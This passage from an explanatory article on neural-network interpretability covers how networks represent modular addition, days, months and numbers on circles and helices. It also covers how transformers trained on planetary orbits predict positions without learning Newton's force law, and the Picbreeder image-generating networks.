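3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(wa + wb)cos(wc) + sin(wa + wb)sin(wc). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

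The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. Adding a second circle with k = 5, where each hour takes up 150°, widens the gap. On that circle, 2 o'clock again scores 1, but 1 and 3 o'clock each score −0.87. Across both circles, 2 o'clock totals 2 and its neighbours total 0 each. The best wrong answers are now 12 and 4 o'clock, which total 1 each.

Using several circles matters even more when the modulus is large. With P = 113 and only the k = 1 circle, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the numbers next to it about −2.

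### Finding and checking the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found these variables with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Each of the 128 positions in the embedding gives a list of 113 values, one per number. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.

The combined weights between the neurons and the output consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the same five frequencies. The ten corresponding combinations of neurons closely followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93% to 98% of their variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance, and each frequency was spread over many neurons.

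To test whether the network depended on these waves, the researchers removed parts of its calculation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

| What remains | Loss |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 0.00000024 |
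| Only the five key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Only the ten wave directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Everything in the neurons' activations except those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Keeping only the key frequencies improved its performance, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. This evidence of a match is unusually complete because it covers the information, its coordinates and how the network uses it.

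Nanda and colleagues also applied these tests to earlier stages of training. The loss on the training questions, measured with the five key frequencies removed, began to rise after about 1,400 passes, so by then the network was starting to depend on them. For thousands of passes, the network was building the right variables with almost no sign of this in its accuracy on unseen questions. That accuracy improved suddenly only after about 9,400 passes, when weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

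Chance largely determines which frequencies a network learns. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 23. They showed that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the winner is the one whose random starting weights are largest and best aligned between input and output. Neurons with the same frequency also end up with evenly spread phases (starting angles), so their errors cancel. Two such networks should therefore both use waves, but not necessarily of the same frequencies.

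### Why a search for digits would fail

The network adds using angles on five circles, whereas people adding on paper use digits and carries. To compute 97 + 45 modulo 113, a person adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, arrives at 142 and subtracts 113 to get 29. The network receives 97 as a single symbol rather than as two digits, and none of its circles has a period related to ten. It also doesn't need to check whether the total passed 113, because 142 and 29 have the same angle on every circle. A test for digits and carries would not find them, even though the network solves the task perfectly in other coordinates.

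The Fourier transform can mislead in the same way if it uses the wrong coordinates. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by logarithm, the embedding has only a few strong frequencies, and the network turns out to be adding on a circle.

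### Clocks and pizzas

The second step of the angle calculation multiplies cosines and sines. Attention heads can multiply, because they scale one set of values by weights computed from another, but a ReLU neuron only adds its inputs and clips the result. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at the same value for every input. In the two networks they examined most closely, one of each kind, the embeddings formed circles. They concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they called the clock, and that the network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which they called the pizza.

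The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which is halfway between the centre and the rim at 210°, half the sum of 270° and 150°. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, 2, and its average is on the rim at 30°. The two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the average. This takes absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

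The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The distance is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The averages for 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 both fall on the centre, so this circle can't distinguish the two sums, even though one answer is 2 o'clock and the other is 12. Networks compensate by using several circles. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. The clock network reached 100% with three circles.

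They also devised two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% similar in the clock network. The other runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right answer's score depends less on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. When they gradually varied the strength of attention across many networks, they found a sharp transition from pizzas to clocks.

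Networks can also solve the task without arranging the numbers in a circle. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% of the one-layer models and 12% or fewer of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### Are the two algorithms really different?

Two later studies by overlapping teams argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they seem. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons by frequency and examined the sums they receive before ReLU. In both kinds of transformer, the sums for all pairs of inputs formed a filled disc, as expected from the pizza's averaging. They would have formed a thin ring if attention had already added the angles. Even a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had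 published produced a disc. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable in this respect, and the study concludes that the pure clock does not occur naturally in practice.

A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which keeps the two input angles separate. The disc is a flattened torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both in one family.

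*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes these solutions as versions of one abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us split a calculation modulo 12 into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. The sum 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4, and 2 is the only hour on the clock with both remainders. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split like this, but a wave can still narrow the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and several waves together single out one number. McCracken and colleagues predicted that networks with learned embeddings would need a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this relationship in clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer networks.

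The newer evidence is strong for the first layer, where both kinds of transformer appear to add waves rather than multiply them. But the outputs still differ in the ways Zhong and colleagues measured, possibly because of later steps. The number of distinct algorithms depends partly on how detailed the description is. The studies agree that the variables in networks with circular embeddings are sines and cosines at a limited set of frequencies.

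### Days and months on a circle

Large language models also arrange some concepts in circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When the researchers replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the layer to its average, the answers shifted almost as much as when they replaced the entire layer. GPT-2 answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about what guessing would achieve, even though it had the circle too.

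A cyclic variable needs two dimensions because a line breaks the cycle somewhere. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, these neighbouring days are as far apart as possible. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be separated, at least roughly, but the coordinates of a circle can't, because a cosine of 0.5 leaves only two possible values for the sine, and changing the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

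Tests for single directions can give misleading results on a circular feature. Suppose a layer contains a perfect 12-hour circle. A linear probe trained to predict the hour as a number from 0 to 11 gets an R² of only 0.63, although the layer determines the hour exactly. A separate yes-or-no probe for each hour would succeed perfectly, but the result would look like 12 unrelated features. Projecting onto the cosine axis alone gives the same value for pairs of hours such as 2 and 10.

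Sparse autoencoders have a similar difficulty. Their training penalises them for using many directions at once, so they tend to learn many directions around a circle and use only a few at a time, instead of describing it with two directions that are both active. One variable then appears as a group of dictionary entries. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping entries with similar directions and plotting each group.

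The points between two days may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's representation toward Sunday and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a representation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by an hour or two.

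When Gupta and colleagues moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day's position and changed quickly between positions. Days in ordinary web text also clustered around the seven positions. The model therefore seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle, and a smooth curve drawn through them can suggest a continuous variable that the model doesn't use.

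### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes three language models that use even more dimensions to represent ordinary numbers. The models represent numbers from 0 to 99 by combining a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this shape a generalised helix, because a line plus one circle makes an ordinary helix. It takes nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. For 27, the angles on the four circles are 180°, 144°, 252° and 97.2°. The angle on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, so a search for digits would partly succeed here, unlike in the network trained modulo 113.

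Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running the model GPT-J on one addition problem and inserting the fitted helix for a number from another. This raised the score of the other problem's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the full activations, 6.13 for their first nine principal components, and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the result doesn't come only from the formula's flexibility. But the helix did worse than principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it may not be the whole representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the clock algorithm, though they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices.

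Periodic patterns alone would have been much weaker evidence. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. The study also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe recovered a number's last digit from them no better than chance. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

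For example, suppose a network represents the numbers 0 to 5 by the values 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. Odd numbers are on average 1 higher than even ones, which produces a peak at period 2, but no single cut-off separates odd from even because the gaps between successive pairs are much larger. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can succeed only if there is a peak, but that even an arbitrarily strong peak does not guarantee success.

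### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that Llama 3.1 8B counts forward in months by ordinary addition instead of rotating the circle on which it represents months. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Layer 18 computes the sum using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The answer doesn't appear on the circle of months until layers 22 to 25. A group of only 28 neurons in layer 18 does the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

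The researchers confirmed this by moving activations between tasks. When they inserted part of the model's state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model output 14 or 114. In general, the output was the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it was never a month. In the other direction, inserting the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

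This changes how to interpret the experiments by Engels and colleagues, at least for this model. Editing the circle for the input month can change the answer by changing which month the model reads, even if the model never rotates the circle to add. The finding also helps locate mistakes. When Llama answered a month question wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, inserting its state from that question into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month (30 into June, in this example).

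## Predicting planetary orbits without the expected forces

A network that adds on a clock can use angles or digits and still give the same answers. Planetary motion offers a similar choice. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force,

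F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law also applies where nothing moves in an ellipse, such as to a falling stone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also makes the step from Kepler to Newton.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded every body's position once a week or once every six months. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. A transformer with 109 million weights learned from 20 billion tokens to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. A token, the unit a transformer reads, is usually a piece of a word, but here it was a position bin. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000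 equal bins covering 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun).

The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network learns from a few examples of a new task, whereas an ordinary probe tests whether a layer contains a variable. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in the cases that the examples leave open in one way rather than another. A physicist who knows that force depends on mass and distance will generalize from a handful of measurements differently from someone who knows only the shapes of orbits.

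The test requires a proposed state φ(x) for each input x, such as the Othello board that results from a list of moves. When there are finitely many states, it has five steps:

1. Flip a coin for each state to give it the answer 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 inputs and label each with the answer for its state.
3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means training it a little further.
4. Record the fine-tuned network's answers to other inputs.
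5. Start again from the original network with new coin flips, 100 times in all, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

Let m_D(x) be the answer to input x after fine-tuning on data set D. The two scores are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB is high if inputs in the same state get the same answer, and D-IB is high if inputs in different states often get different answers. A network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so both scores are needed. Because two states receive the same coin flip half the time, even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB of only 0.5. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

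Suppose a walker starts at position 1, the left end of a line, and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. A fine-tuned network that bases its answer on the last letter will tend to treat R and RRL differently, which lowers R-IB, and to treat R and RR the same, which lowers D-IB.

The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so they don't change with how the state is written. Relabelling Othello discs from black and white to mine and theirs doesn't affect them, although it greatly changed the results of linear probes.

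Orbits have continuously varying states, so the test needs a graded version. Vafa and colleagues described the state by six numbers: the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun, and the two masses. Each new task was to predict a weighted sum of these numbers. For a pair of inputs, they measured how close the fine-tuned networks' predictions were,

I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

and compared the result with the same quantity for a reference model that received the six numbers directly. If the network extended the examples according to the Newtonian state, the two quantities would agree for every pair. They did not. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

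### Five false laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the force vectors poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To find the law implied by its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which automatically searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

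This search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five didn't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the reference model, which predicted each force from the two most similar known states.

The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that the transformer's force predictions followed no simple law. The formulas don't necessarily mean that it switches between five laws, because they all come from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a search that can't find a good formula may return a different bad one for each sample. The search worked on the reference model's accurate predictions, but this doesn't show that it is stable on inaccurate ones.

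The reference model also had an advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but so is the planet's resistance to acceleration, so a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a heavy star. The transformer was given only positions, which contain information about the star's mass but almost none about the planet's. The ceiling for predicting force from these orbits, in the sense used earlier for Othello, is therefore below 1.

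Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They included two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so in principle the model only had to work out the distance. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That transformer's implied force law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong. Missing information about mass therefore can't explain the whole failure.

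Three general-purpose language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a small version of the task. They received 450 positions and ten force values per orbit, without being told that the values were forces. These models are now more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The coin-flip version of the probe was used on two simpler systems, Othello and the walker on a line with up to five positions. Every network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. The table gives the scores for three types of network. LSTMs and Mamba-2, unlike transformers, read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary.

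| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On the line, all the networks scored well with two positions, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not improve the transformer's scores. A copy that started from random weights had the same R-IB and a higher D-IB.

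Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped states by which moves were legal. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, so a network can predict legal moves without telling them apart. To test this, they split D-IB by whether two different states allow the same moves. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five types of network they tested showed such a gap on both systems. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

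A low D-IB is compatible with an accurate internal board, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT, in which linear probes read nearly every square and edits to the board changed the predicted moves. The tests measure different things, and random labels are a hard case for a network that stores the board square by square. In such a network, two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations. After 100 examples, the network will tend to give both boards the same label, even though their labels were chosen by separate coin flips.

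The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB in Othello was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.58 and its D-IB was 0.85.

The earlier training helped on more natural tasks. When fine-tuned to report which colour had more discs, a transformer that had learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The probe is good evidence that predicting moves doesn't make a network treat the board as the basic unit for every new task, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent the board. The orbit experiment is less open to this objection because its tasks were smooth functions of the state.

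### Neighbouring positions as unrelated symbols

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined how the transformer received its data to find the cause of the failure. Each of the 7,000 bins had its own randomly initialized embedding of 768 numbers. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but their initial embeddings were no more related than those of bins 1 and 7,000, so the network had to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

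The network learned this order only roughly. Liu and colleagues took the published network and fitted the best linear readout of position from its embeddings, which had an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate. When they plotted a circular orbit using these readouts, the points formed four fuzzy clouds, one per quadrant, instead of a circle. A network needs the distance to the sun to compute an inverse-square force, and errors in position make that distance inaccurate.

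However, a linear readout can underestimate what the embeddings contain, as it does when hours are arranged on a circle. The transformer must also have had some precise way of relating bins to predict positions as well as it did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly, but they show that a good linear map does form under other conditions.

They found those conditions with a simpler system, a point that moves back and forth along a line. For V bins and D training tokens, the share of position that the linear readout missed was roughly

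1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Adding data helped less when the dataset was already very large, and making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped. Using fewer bins was the most effective change, but bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, so that it doesn't have to learn the map. Vafa and colleagues tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to accumulating errors. The network continues an orbit by using its own predictions as inputs, so small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Rounding to the nearest bin removes some of that error at each step. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to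 the input positions during training, the network became less sensitive to its own errors, and continuous coordinates then beat bins at every data size they tested.

### Two positions or a hundred

Continuous coordinates alone didn't lead the network to Newton's variables. The other cause was the length of its context, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration a from its current position, and for a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

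r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it toward the sun. Suppose a planet circles at distance 1 with speed 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is 1, and that Δt = 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step earlier, continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the third term adds (−0.04, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199) and matches the true position to three decimal places. Two positions are enough to predict the next, and older ones add nothing if the data are exact.

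Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths on the orbits of single planets around a fixed sun. They fitted linear probes for two sets of variables. The Newtonian set was the size of the force and its two components. The Keplerian set was half the ellipse's length, half its width, and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points toward the planet's closest approach to the sun and is longer for more elongated orbits.

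| Context | Force variables (R²) | Ellipse parameters (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, as contexts grew longer, the ellipse parameters became steadily easier to read, the forces became harder to read, and long-range predictions became more accurate. Liu and colleagues explain this by noise: fitting an ellipse to a hundred points averages out their errors, while a calculation from two points carries any error forward.

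An R² of 0.9 doesn't mean that the network lacks the variable. The force points from the planet to the sun, so a linear readout of the position partly predicts it. For circular orbits with radii spread evenly from 0.5 to 2, the range in these data, the horizontal position alone predicts the horizontal force with an R² of 0.28. The networks with long contexts therefore had much of the force in linear form, but the probe missed about a hundred times as much of it as in the networks with two positions.

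The probes don't show whether either network uses these variables. If the network with two positions computes the third term of the formula, increasing its encoded force by one unit during a run should shift the next predicted position by Δt² = 0.04. These results also don't show what would happen in the original experiment, because Liu and colleagues used a single planet, one time interval and a sun of fixed strength.

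### Is an ellipse less natural than a force?

Liu and colleagues describe the network with two positions as a physicist and the one with a hundred as a curve-fitter. But for an undisturbed planet, the two descriptions contain the same information. Take a planet at (1, 0) moving upward at speed 1.2, again with a pull of 1 at distance 1. Half the length of its ellipse is

1/(2/r − v²) = 1/(2 − 1.44) = 1.79

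The planet is at its closest approach, a distance of 1, which equals the half-length of 1.79 times (1 − e), where e measures how elongated the ellipse is. So e = 1 − 1/1.79 = 0.44, and half the width is 1.79 × √(1 − 0.44²) = 1.60. These values, together with the direction of closest approach, the planet's place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, determine its position and velocity. They can also be calculated from its position and velocity, so a network that stores the ellipse in this form has re-encoded the state variables without losing information.

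The ellipse is practical to use because its parameters stay constant, so a network can estimate them once and then only has to track the planet's position. Astronomers describe orbits with similar parameters for the same reason. The force changes at every step and doesn't fully describe the state, because it doesn't include the planet's velocity.

The argument for using force as a variable is that it should still work in situations outside the training data. Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass while a planet was on a circular orbit. Newton's law would still apply, with half the force, and the planet would escape along a parabola, but a network that continues the old ellipse would predict another orbit. Adding a second large planet or a rocket engine would also disturb the elliptical orbit without changing the law of force. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks with Newtonian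 variables would handle such changes better.

Neither study's training data contained disturbances like these, so storing ellipses did not make a network's predictions worse. Whether its variables count as natural depends on their use. Kepler's variables are at least as good as Newton's for predicting how an undisturbed orbit continues, but Newton's are better for predicting the effect of an intervention because each cause enters the calculation separately.

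### Orbits that fit more than one law

Sometimes the data can't determine the law, whatever the network does with them. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. For a planet at position q, the two accelerations are

gravity: a = −q/|q|³  spring: a = −q

Under both laws, the pull at distance 1 has size 1. A planet that starts there at speed 1, moving at right angles to the pull, travels around the same circle at the same speed under either one. A perfect recording of this orbit, however long, can't show which law produced it.

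Releasing the planet from rest at distance 2 can distinguish the two laws. Gravity would pull it inward with an acceleration of 1/4, while the spring would pull it with an acceleration of 2. After 0.4 time units, the two predicted distances differ by 0.138. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, choosing the law with the closer prediction is wrong 24.5% of the time after one release and 0.3% of the time after 16. Repeated measurements of the circular orbit leave the error rate at 50%.

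Measurement time and starting distance also affect how easily a researcher can tell the two laws apart. To identify the correct law 99% of the time, a researcher needs 179 releases when measuring after 0.2 time units but only 3 when measuring after 0.6. For a planet that starts at a distance of about 1.03, both laws predict the same distance at time 0.6, although the planet follows a slightly different path under each.

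Yuan and Liu generalize the example. For a broad class of possible laws, a learner can recover the true one to any accuracy if and only if every two different laws give different results in at least one available experiment. If two laws agree in all the available experiments, no learner can guarantee a smaller error than that of a compromise halfway between them. This condition is related to the identifiability results for images, with experiments taking the place of labels or assumptions about the factors.

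This ambiguity doesn't explain the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. A spring-like pull also produces ellipses, but with the sun at the centre instead of at a focus, so the elongated orbits in their data rule it out. However, Kepler's rules and Newton's law predict identical positions for undisturbed planets, so more recordings of such planets can't favour a network that computes forces over one that fits ellipses. That preference has to come from the network's design or training, such as the limit of two positions.

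Another problem arises when nobody knows how many units of the hidden variable one unit on the sensor's scale represents. Doubling the hidden variable and halving the sensor's sensitivity leaves every reading unchanged. In some systems, no choice of pushes or starting points will reveal the true scale, so the researcher needs to measure an object whose state is already known. Yuan and Liu point out that calling one of a network's internal coordinates "velocity" is no substitute for such a measurement.

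Researchers are starting to build this distinction into their tests. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a simulated two-body universe with a hidden property and an invented force law, which can be made identifiable or unidentifiable. Because the law is invented, a language model can't recall it from a textbook. A failure to find the law counts against the model only when the law is identifiable, since otherwise the experiment doesn't provide enough information to determine it.

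### Where physical structure has to enter

If training on recorded orbits doesn't lead a network to learn forces, researchers can add physical knowledge to the network. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried adding it in several places. They kept a transformer about the same size as the original, with 7,000 bins per coordinate, and trained it on 100,000 orbits. The transformer was then given 32 positions of each test planet and had to predict the next 128.

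One change was to train the network to also output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. The average squared error of the continued orbits fell from 1.08 to 0.14 squared astronomical units. The size of this gain is uncertain because the ordinary networks varied so much between training runs, but the extra task reduced the error in all five pairs of runs. Its advantage was less clear over a control task that used a quantity that isn't conserved, with lower error in three of the five pairs. Training the network to output the force, the variable a physicist would probably choose first, gave an average error of 4.88, also with very large variation.

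Another change gave the network the distances and relative motions of the bodies in a form that stays the same when the system is rotated. This reduced the forecast error to 0.06, from 0.20 for a network that used only positions relative to the star. But a linear probe still could not recover a usable estimate of acceleration. The probe, which left the network unchanged, had a normalised error of 0.987 without the added geometry and 0.988 with it, where 1 is the error from predicting no acceleration. The added geometry also made forecasts much worse outside the training conditions. With four planets instead of one, the error rose to about 50,000, compared with 104 for the simpler network.

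A third change improved force predictions the most. It trained the network to predict how its representation of a planet changes from one moment to the next. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, the average agreement between predicted and true force directions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary network. This comparison used a single training run of each network.

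Christou and colleagues also studied networks that take pictures of pendulums and springs as input. One version estimated position and velocity from two images, then used learned equations of motion to calculate all later states. Over 400 steps, its typical error in a pendulum's angle was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a network that kept predicting image features. Those features were identical in both versions, so the gain came from using the equations to calculate the next state. The gain disappeared when gravity was 50% stronger than in training, with errors of 0.91 radians for the version that used the equations and 0.87 for the other.

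A network can therefore represent the right state and still move it forward incorrectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turn this into a formal requirement. Let z_t be the network's representation at time t, s_t the true state, a_t an action such as a push, and f the network's own prediction rule. They call the network faithful if, once it has seen enough of the past,

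- f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}, so predicting the next representation gives the same result as waiting and observing it
- equal representations always mean equal states, so no part of the state is lost.

A probe can help only with the second condition. In one test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the exact state of a pole balanced on a cart as the representation and added errors to the rule for predicting the next state. Probes still read the state perfectly at every level of error, but a controller that relied on the predictions got steadily worse as the errors grew.

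They found the same problem in three kinds of trained agent that learn an internal model of a simple mechanical system and use it to choose actions. None solved its task by modelling the motion faithfully. Some that learned from images controlled a pendulum or a cart well even though their internal predictions soon became wrong. When the researchers removed the parts of one such agent that had learned directly from reward, so that it planned with its internal model alone, its performance dropped sharply. The agents that learned from images often had trouble with velocity because they had to infer it from changes between frames.

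## Two networks that draw the same picture differently

Researchers need a list of candidate variables to test a network for forces or ellipse parameters. When a network draws a picture, they can instead look at everything each neuron does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw practically the same picture. In each pair, people bred one network by choosing images they liked, and the other was trained with gradient descent to copy the first network's picture.

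### From coordinates to colours

Each of these networks draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal coordinate x, vertical coordinate y and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture, which therefore shows the network's response to all its inputs. A picture from an ordinary image generator shows only one of the generator's many possible outputs.

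Plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel gives a neuron image, which likewise shows the neuron's complete behaviour. A language model has far too many possible inputs to plot this way.

Such a network is called a compositional pattern-producing network. Its neurons use a mix of activation functions that make regular patterns easy to produce. A sine, for example, produces stripes. The Gaussian function 2e^(−x²) − 1 has the same value at x and −x, so a neuron that applies it to x responds identically on the left and right of the picture. If later neurons get their horizontal information only from this neuron, their images are symmetric too.

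### Picbreeder

The bred networks come from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by randomly altering the weights in the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestors.

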